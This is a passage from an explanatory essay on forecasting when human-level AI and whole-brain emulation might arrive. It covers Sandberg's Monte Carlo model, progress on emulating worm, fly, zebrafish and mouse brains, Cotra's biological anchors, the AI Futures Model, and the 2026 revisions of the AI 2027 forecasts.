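| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6.

The computing figures come from multiplying the number of parts by the calculations each part needs per step and the number of steps per second. At level 5, that is 10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ calculations × 10⁴ steps, or 10²². (The inputs listed for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, which would delay its two dates by about four and six years.)

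The dates then depend on how fast computing gets cheaper. A dollar buys ten times as much processing every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend, and every 6.4 years on the ordinary computer trend. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing as level 4, or four tenfold steps, so it arrives 14 years later on the first trend and 26 years later on the second. A budget of $1 billion removes three tenfold steps, which brings every date forward by 11 or 19 years. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person, so emulating a mouse instead of a person brings the dates forward by the same amount. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

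The supercomputer trend has already proved too optimistic for level 4. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons (2026) estimates that even a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), far more than $1 million could buy. On the ordinary computer trend, a billion-dollar project would have had enough processing power in 2023. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, but the model ran at 1/120 of real-time speed. The GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another, a delay that the roadmap's count of calculations leaves out.

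These dates are all for hardware alone. According to the roadmap, the computers of 2008 could already run a fairly detailed emulation of a honeybee brain, so inadequate hardware can't explain why nobody has emulated one since.

### Sandberg's distribution of dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, included the other two requirements and replaced single dates with probabilities. His program draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out when emulation would arrive, and repeats the process 100,000 times. The inputs are:

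- the level of detail, centred on about level 5, which determines how much computing the emulation needs
- the budget for computing, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely
- the future price of computing, from an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of historical data
- the year when serious work on scanning a human brain begins, with each of the next 30 years equally likely
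- how long scanning takes to succeed after that, with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10
- how long neuroscientists need to learn to turn a scan into a working model, counted from the same start and with a standard deviation of 30 years

Emulation arrives when the last requirement is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose that in one run enough computing is available in 2050, research begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience takes 28. Scanning is then ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2058, so emulation arrives in 2058.

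Brain simulation has to wait for the slowest of its three requirements, so its forecast is later than any single requirement would suggest. If each requirement had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, there would be only a 12.5% chance that all three were ready by then. The delay is somewhat smaller in Sandberg's model, because scanning and neuroscience share a start date and tend to be early or late together.

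The median date was 2064, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2053, 75% by 2080 and 2.4% before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. Including those runs lowers the chance by 2064 to 40% and moves the median to about 2072, using linear interpolation between the original median and upper quartile. The model also assumes that scans can eventually be turned into working brains, and doubts about this would lower the probabilities further.

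Hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Which requirement comes last affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will emulate the brains of small animals years before they can emulate a human brain. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could follow a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress.

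*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objected to the S-shaped curve because it implies that the price of computing will stop falling around 2040. A later version of Sandberg's paper also includes a curve without a price floor.

| Computing data and curve | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Runs that never have enough computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 data, S-shaped | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
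| 2001 data, S-shaped | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential, no floor | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, given long enough |

Removing the floor delays the median date for emulation by 51 years, because the exponential curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. The choice between two reasonable ways of fitting one trend therefore shifts the median by more than the gap between the quartiles of either forecast. Sandberg describes his other inputs as "the author's own guesses", and he had the least evidence about the time needed for neuroscience.

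### What researchers have mapped and run

Most of the work has focused on four animals. The table shows the progress on each, based mainly on the 2025 report and its summary.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 300 | 6,200 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Not yet counted | Scanned, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
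| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 million per cubic millimetre | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |

The first map of the worm, published in 1986 after 15 years of work, combined slices from several animals. Forty years later, no program reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in the model pass only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm can't react to what it touches. The project also lacked measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry current in and out of cells, and had to infer their properties from other species.

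BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes the senses and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo written with help from an AI model, BAAIWorm's synapses have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn. Real worms learn to approach smells they associate with food.

Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm as evidence that wiring maps don't lead to working models. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. This explanation is fair, but it also weakens the case for extrapolating from one animal to the next, and Schons himself writes that each organism often needs its own breakthroughs in method.

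The most impressive brain model is of the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map of an adult fly's brain to connect about 140,000 simulated neurons. When they sent sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding at rates that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced the brain activity behind grooming. But Schons notes that the researchers silenced most of the model so that it would not interfere with feeding, and that it did not fly, socialise or learn.

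Claims about digital flies soon went much further. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, cite an article in The Verge headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". Their paper supports the headline, explaining that the FlyWire map omits much of what determines when neurons fire. Shiu co-authored the paper even though his equity in a company called Eon Systems gives him some financial reason to be optimistic.

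Part of the dispute is over definitions. The online summary of the 2025 report sets a low standard for a "minimal brain emulation", requiring nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, several cell types, simple firing neurons and realistic timing. Shiu's model comes close to meeting it. But Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can meet the minimum without being accurate, and an "uploaded fly" ought at least to behave like a fly.

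Zebrafish larvae may offer the best test of whether better data will help brain simulation. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. They expected to finish its wiring map in 2026. Existing models reproduce how larvae swim to keep up with a moving background. With activity and wiring data from the same fish, modellers will be able to check whether a wiring map improves predictions of individual neurons' activity.

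In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The project also recorded activity in the same tissue. People have corrected only a small fraction of the traced neurons. The largest detailed models of the mouse brain cover single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex, and their builders have to infer much of the wiring with algorithms.

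The Fudan simulation had over a million times as many neurons as that column, but it was much further from an emulation. Its wiring came from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and each neuron had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which takes about ten hours. The result shows that computers can simulate that many neurons, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone knows how to connect them.

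### What a wiring map leaves out

Two synapses that look the same under an electron microscope can have different effects. The images show each cell's shape but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has and which ion channels lie nearby. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread beyond the synapse. In the worm, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted.

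Recording a brain's activity doesn't fully determine the missing values, because many different settings can produce the same activity. Modellers can choose values that make the simulated brain perform a particular task, but may have to choose them again when the task changes. Kording and colleagues propose measuring the chemistry, structure and electrical behaviour of the same pieces of tissue, then training a machine-learning system to predict behaviour from images. The trained system could fill in the missing values for brains that are too large to record. The large matched datasets it would need don't exist yet. The researchers suggest the retina as a first test and accept that failure there would end the programme.

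Learning is even harder to simulate. Synapses change in strength over minutes and hours, and new connections form over days. Researchers can't watch this happen throughout a brain at the necessary resolution, because scanning destroys the tissue. The LessWrong memo argues that a model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not for longer. A model with slightly wrong learning rules might think coherently at first but gradually change in personality.

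A human emulation with fixed synapses would also fail most of the definitions of human-level AI, because it could not learn a new job.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, made the most famous prediction. In 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. Nobody has yet built even a mouse brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and roughly €1 billion in funding over a decade. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report, this work produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

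The ten-year forecast was wrong by a wide margin, which is strong evidence against assuming that money and computers are enough. It is weaker evidence about the 2008 roadmap, which predicted human emulation by mid-century, and only if level 5 was sufficient.

Forecasts of mapping costs, however, have fallen. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the report's estimate for correction to roughly $90–260 million and its total to $290–560 million.

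Nobody has yet completed a mouse connectome, but Schons now thinks one could take about five years and cost $100 million. That estimate also depends on cheaper imaging, which he expects from expansion microscopy, a method that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. Elsewhere in the same essay, he says the first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions", which fits the calculation better.

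His dates for emulation are more cautious. He expects an accurate model of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which would put the human model as late as the end of the century. The human model he forecasts is a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person's.

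The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes human emulation as "a matter of when, not if" and probably a few decades away. An Allen Institute scientist co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons, so the two forecasts are not independent.

### Which route is likely to come first

Sandberg's model gives emulation about a 2% chance of arriving before 2040, counting the runs in which it never succeeds. AI Impacts' latest survey gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, and the Metaculus median for the first general AI system is 2032. The LessWrong memo claims that "everyone who's thought about this" expects AGI before human emulation. It cites no survey, but the published dates are mostly consistent with the claim. The main exception is the survey's date of 2098 for full automation of labour. For anyone who trusts that date more than the HLMI date, emulation is a serious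 candidate to arrive first.

The difference in effort also favours AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The memo puts the field's annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars, while AI receives hundreds of billions. AI developers can sell useful products long before AI reaches human level and use the revenue to develop the next ones, but there are few customers for a partial brain emulation.

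Even a successful emulation might not count as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than human workers. The memo estimates that one emulation running in real time would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of the GPUs that AI companies used in the early 2020s.

The best counterargument is that AI could speed up emulation. It has already removed much of the labour of tracing neurons, which in 2023 looked like the largest cost of mapping a mouse brain. Schons doubts that such gains will extend to the whole process, because many steps depend on one another and involve living or preserved tissue. If a project needed ten years to trace neurons and ten years for experiments, AI that made the tracing instantaneous would still leave ten years of work.

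More capable AI could also design the experiments and run automated laboratories, but physical limits would remain. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Neurons grown for experiments need months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. The author expects the work to take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, even with superintelligent help. On that view, human-level AI would have to come first, and emulation could follow soon after.

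Emulation could arrive before AGI only if AI became good enough to transform neuroscience without becoming generally capable, or if AI development slowed while brain research continued. Governments could cause such a slowdown by limiting the training of advanced AI but not neuroscience. Much larger budgets for emulation would also help, although according to the memo, they are unlikely to come before AGI.

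## Models that calculate a date

The human brain's processing power is a clue to how much computation human-level AI might need, even if nobody ever copies a brain. Moravec used it that way in the 1980s, and later forecasters turned the idea into models that calculate a date. The forecaster estimates the resources a milestone requires, projects how fast AI developers' resources will grow, and finds the year when they will be sufficient.

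Many of these models measure resources in effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers can afford five times as much computation each year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The number of years until it reaches a requirement R is

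t = ln(R / (5 × 10²⁶)) / ln 15

| Requirement | Wait at 15-fold growth | Wait at 4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 10³³ FLOP | 5.4 years | 10.5 years |

If two forecasters' estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of a thousand, their dates differ by only 2.6 years when growth is fast, but by 5.0 years when it is slow. A forecaster who is very unsure of the requirement can therefore still give a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as the fast growth lasts.

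### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy became the best-known model of this kind. To forecast when transformative AI would arrive, she made six estimates of the computation needed to train it with 2020 algorithms, each based on a quantity from biology. She then gave each of these "anchors" a weight.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
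| Lifetime | The computation one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
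| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since neurons first evolved | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person turns 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so the lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP. The training run in the example above is 500 times as large, so AI systems evidently need far more computation than a child does to learn as much. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which no developer could afford this century without enormous improvements in algorithms.

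Cotra gives most of the weight to the three network anchors. Larger networks need more training data, and in her model each piece of data takes more computation if the system must act for a long time before getting feedback on its actions. She calls this wait the "horizon", which is unrelated to METR's time horizon. Each of the three anchors assumes a different range of horizons, and the midpoint of each range is a thousand times as long as the one before, which multiplies the computation required by a thousand.

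To estimate the resources available for training, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Until spending reaches its limit, these trends together increase effective computation about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.3 doublings.

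The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then

P = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

where each w is the weight of an anchor and each F is the chance that its requirement is no greater than the effective compute available by then. Suppose that in some year those chances are 90% for the lifetime anchor, 60%, 30% and 5% for the three networks, 20% for the genome and zero for evolution. The total is 28%. Cotra's own figures gave a median of about 2050.

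Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Karnofsky, by contrast, called the report the most informative forecast he knew of, and he gave PASTA a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Supporters of brain-based forecasts point out that Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used them decades ago to predict dates that now look better than most of their contemporaries' predictions. That assessment is generous, because the only one of those dates that has passed is Moravec's first, 2010, and it was wrong.

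In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. This was partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, which she expected to bring the remaining capabilities soon after, and partly because she had concluded that progress was faster than she had assumed. She has kept revising in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a Planned Obsolescence post written after she joined METR, she revisits the software engineering forecasts she made in January 2026, which within weeks felt "much too conservative" to her.

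The growth rates were the weakest part of the 2020 model. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about eight years, roughly three times as long as at 15-fold. Tom Davidson's later model, which also based its computing requirement on the brain, first gave 2040 for AGI, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for computing and algorithms. Much of the shift towards earlier dates therefore did not depend on a new estimate of how much computation intelligence requires.

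### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that bases its requirement on benchmarks rather than on the human brain. Its first milestone is the automated coder. The simplest version would extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the horizon an automated coder would need, but nobody knows what that horizon is. Kokotajlo estimated in December that AI would have to complete tasks that take humans three years, with 80% reliability. Others suggested far longer or far shorter horizons.

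The model then allows the trend to speed up or slow down. Growth in computing and staff may slow as companies run short of chips, electricity and money, which would delay the milestone. AI that helps with AI research would bring it forward. Each doubling may also be easier than the last and so take less time, since a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one.

To work out how much AI speeds up research, the model follows a company's software research step by step:

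1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labour. Extra workers in parallel bring diminishing returns, so in the default settings four times as much labour is worth only twice as much speed.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Each can make up for a shortage of the other only to a limited extent. Programmers who worked instantly would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.
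3. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste", gives the research effort R. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
4. Research effort raises software efficiency S, and effective compute E is S multiplied by training compute C.

In symbols, the last step is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R and E = C × S

Dividing the first equation by S shows that software efficiency grows at the rate R/S^β. The number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.3, the same research effort yields half the growth rate once software is ten times as efficient. Higher effective compute produces better AI agents, which add to the research effort and can offset or exceed this decline.

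Like Sandberg, the authors run their model many times with randomly drawn inputs. They base some inputs on data and describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Each then adjusts the result for what he thinks the model leaves out. In December, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to account for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

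### From AI 2027 to 2032 and back

The table shows the two longest-standing forecasters' median dates, after adjustment. The milestone changes twice. A "superhuman coder" is a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later than either and can replace human researchers as well as programmers.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
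| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its team's median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, though 2027 was still his most likely year. Other team members expected slower progress. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the "80th percentile" of speed.

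Many readers missed this. When the December dates came out, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* described a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. Kokotajlo replied that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

Little of the December change came from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help researchers before it could replace programmers. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing and staff added another year, and so did counting the computing power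 that experiments need. The last year came from revised settings. About seven months of it reflected METR's 80% horizon growing more slowly than expected.

In April 2026 the evidence played a larger part. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's revised task suite and added three new models, whose horizons continued the faster growth seen since 2024. Revenue from coding agents had also risen sharply. Kokotajlo made one change on judgement alone, cutting the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at his new doubling time of four months accounts for about six months of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. Other forecasters reacted to the same models. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains a similar revision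 by saying that two generations of coding models in a row had beaten its author's expectations.

In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that there may be no finite time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 then takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028.

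Present uplift is the least certain of these numbers. Answers to an Anthropic staff survey in April averaged 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

The team also tried extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company, and the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same three people chose the settings for each method, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own numbers. The agreement would be stronger evidence if independent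 people had chosen the settings.

Before this update, the team had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some authors had assumed they did not. From August, the forecasts are for AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible.

### The November revision

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

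They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast.) In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. He had put the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

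| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automated share of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth of uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
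| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

The last row needs the most caution. To obtain it, the authors threw away every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. At most 4% of the runs matched, so the date comes from the extreme tail of a model that had failed to predict the present. Also requiring a plausible value for May made the dates later. The authors looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion, so they don't know whether the remaining runs matched the estimate for the right reason.

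All six methods also depend on evidence from one company, and outsiders can check little of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that the index it relied on covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the improvement look larger by comparison. Staff claimed to work 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR also thought its estimate could be too low if automation spread to more research tasks.

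A surprising measurement prompted the November change, but the 80% share was METR's guess, and the step from "twice as fast now" to "researchers replaced next year" was the forecasters' own inference. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the same report by putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were reacting too strongly to METR's report after reacting too little to what AI companies had been saying for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

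### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each measurable quantity, where 1 means that it changed as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, but that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

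The result depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors considered these a worse guide. By August 2026 they put the range at 70–90%, partly because they had newer data. They had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so not all of the increase over February's figure reflects progress.

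Todd points out that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which apparently hasn't happened. The authors consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, although they suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure it.

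They also use the grades to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The calculation assumes the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same order, only slower. Two years of revenue and benchmark scores are decent evidence that the scenario's authors understood the trends of 2025 and 2026, but very little evidence about the next part, in which AI takes over the research.

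In November the team calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches only five months later. Reality could therefore be ahead of the scenario on this measure, which drives the scenario's events, while being behind it on most others.

### Unknown requirements and assumed curves

Forecasters have to guess how good AI must be before it can automate a job, and reasonable guesses differ enormously when ability is measured in time horizons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took a horizon of one month at 80% reliability as the point where automation might speed up AI research substantially. With a doubling time of 170 days, that was four years away. Requiring a horizon of one year instead of one month would have added 20 months.

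The table shows how much the calculated date depends on the requirement and on the shape of the curve. It assumes a starting 80% horizon of one hour, a working year of 2,000 hours, and a first doubling that takes four months.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Wait if every doubling takes 4 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |
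| 3 working years | 12.6 | 50 months | 29 months |
| 125 working years | 17.9 | 72 months | 34 months |
| Any length at all | Unlimited | Never | 40 months |

On the accelerating curve, the requirement hardly affects the date, because the doublings get so short that the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting point hardly affects it either, since the horizon would still become infinite in 40 months if AI could manage only one-second tasks today.

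The *AI 2027* timeline model used a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the model. A central complaint was that the equation had an early date built into it, and that the short record of past horizons could not justify choosing that curve over others.

The authors have a theoretical reason for assuming faster-than-exponential growth. People can complete projects of any length if they have enough time, so AI that matched them at everything would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. If AI is ever to match people, the trend must therefore eventually break upwards, but it need not do so smoothly or soon. The December model lets users choose a steady exponential instead. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, that choice alone moved the forecast arrival of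 the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Combining the steady exponential with the recent four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

Recent data suggest some kind of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to the history of four measures of AI capability and checks how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. But the apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single improvement in method can make a trend steeper once without making every later doubling faster. Kokotajlo leaned towards that explanation in December.

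### Limits on computing power

Effective compute cannot keep growing 15-fold a year if its inputs become too scarce. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers could probably manage training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Reaching a requirement of 10³³ FLOP from there would take a 5,000-fold gain from algorithms, or nearly eight years if they improve threefold a year. Developing better algorithms also requires experiments that use computing power, so a shortage would slow that progress too.

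Toby Ord has drawn attention to the cost of using AI as well as the cost of training it. He argues that recent gains have come at exponentially rising expense, and that the hourly cost of running some models on long tasks is approaching what a person would charge. If so, AI might be able to do a job years before using it made financial sense.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for a similar reason that the faster trend would end and progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had begun by spending little on reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that spending quickly. Once it made up a large share of their computing budgets, it could grow only as fast as those budgets did.

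The AI Futures Model already includes a slowdown in computing, so the objection is weaker against it than against a line drawn through METR's graph. METR's investigation is also evidence against an early slowdown, at least at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which suggests that software can improve quickly without such growth. METR also saw no obstacle in computing, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

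### Abilities that more computing may not buy

Every model in this family assumes that enough effective compute produces the milestone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects this assumption for today's language models because he thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that larger models of the same kind won't acquire them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has estimated that AGI is about ten years away, partly because AI agents don't keep learning from their work as employees do. Second Thoughts argues that little about AGI can be inferred from METR's trend, except that the most aggressive forecasts are probably wrong.

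Kokotajlo accepts that continual learning and learning from little data are plausible obstacles, but he doubts that AI needs either to automate its own research. A company could train its systems on a far wider range of long tasks and let them pool the experience of millions of copies. If research then sped up, it could supply whatever abilities were still missing. This last step is the weak one, because it fails if good research depends on the missing ability.

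The two sides could learn most from evidence about research taste, but the evidence so far conflicts. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed in its November tests. Yet according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste. P-Zero's tasks had answers that could be checked, while METR's task did not. A critic could reasonably argue that models were always going to develop taste on checkable tasks first.

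The equations include none of this, so the forecasters adjust for it by hand. In August, Halstead's settings gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Someone who takes LeCun's objection more seriously can make a larger cut. If she gives it a 40% chance of being right, and thinks it would rule out an automated coder by 2030, Halstead's original 70% becomes 42%.

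## Why the date is kept apart from takeoff speed

The models above forecast when AI will be able to take over the research that improves it. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then advances from a stated starting level to a much higher one. Someone can be fairly sure of the date and have little idea of the speed, or the reverse.

The argument over takeoff speed is older than most of the evidence about dates. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly debated it in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt change once AI could improve itself.

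### Where the clock starts and stops

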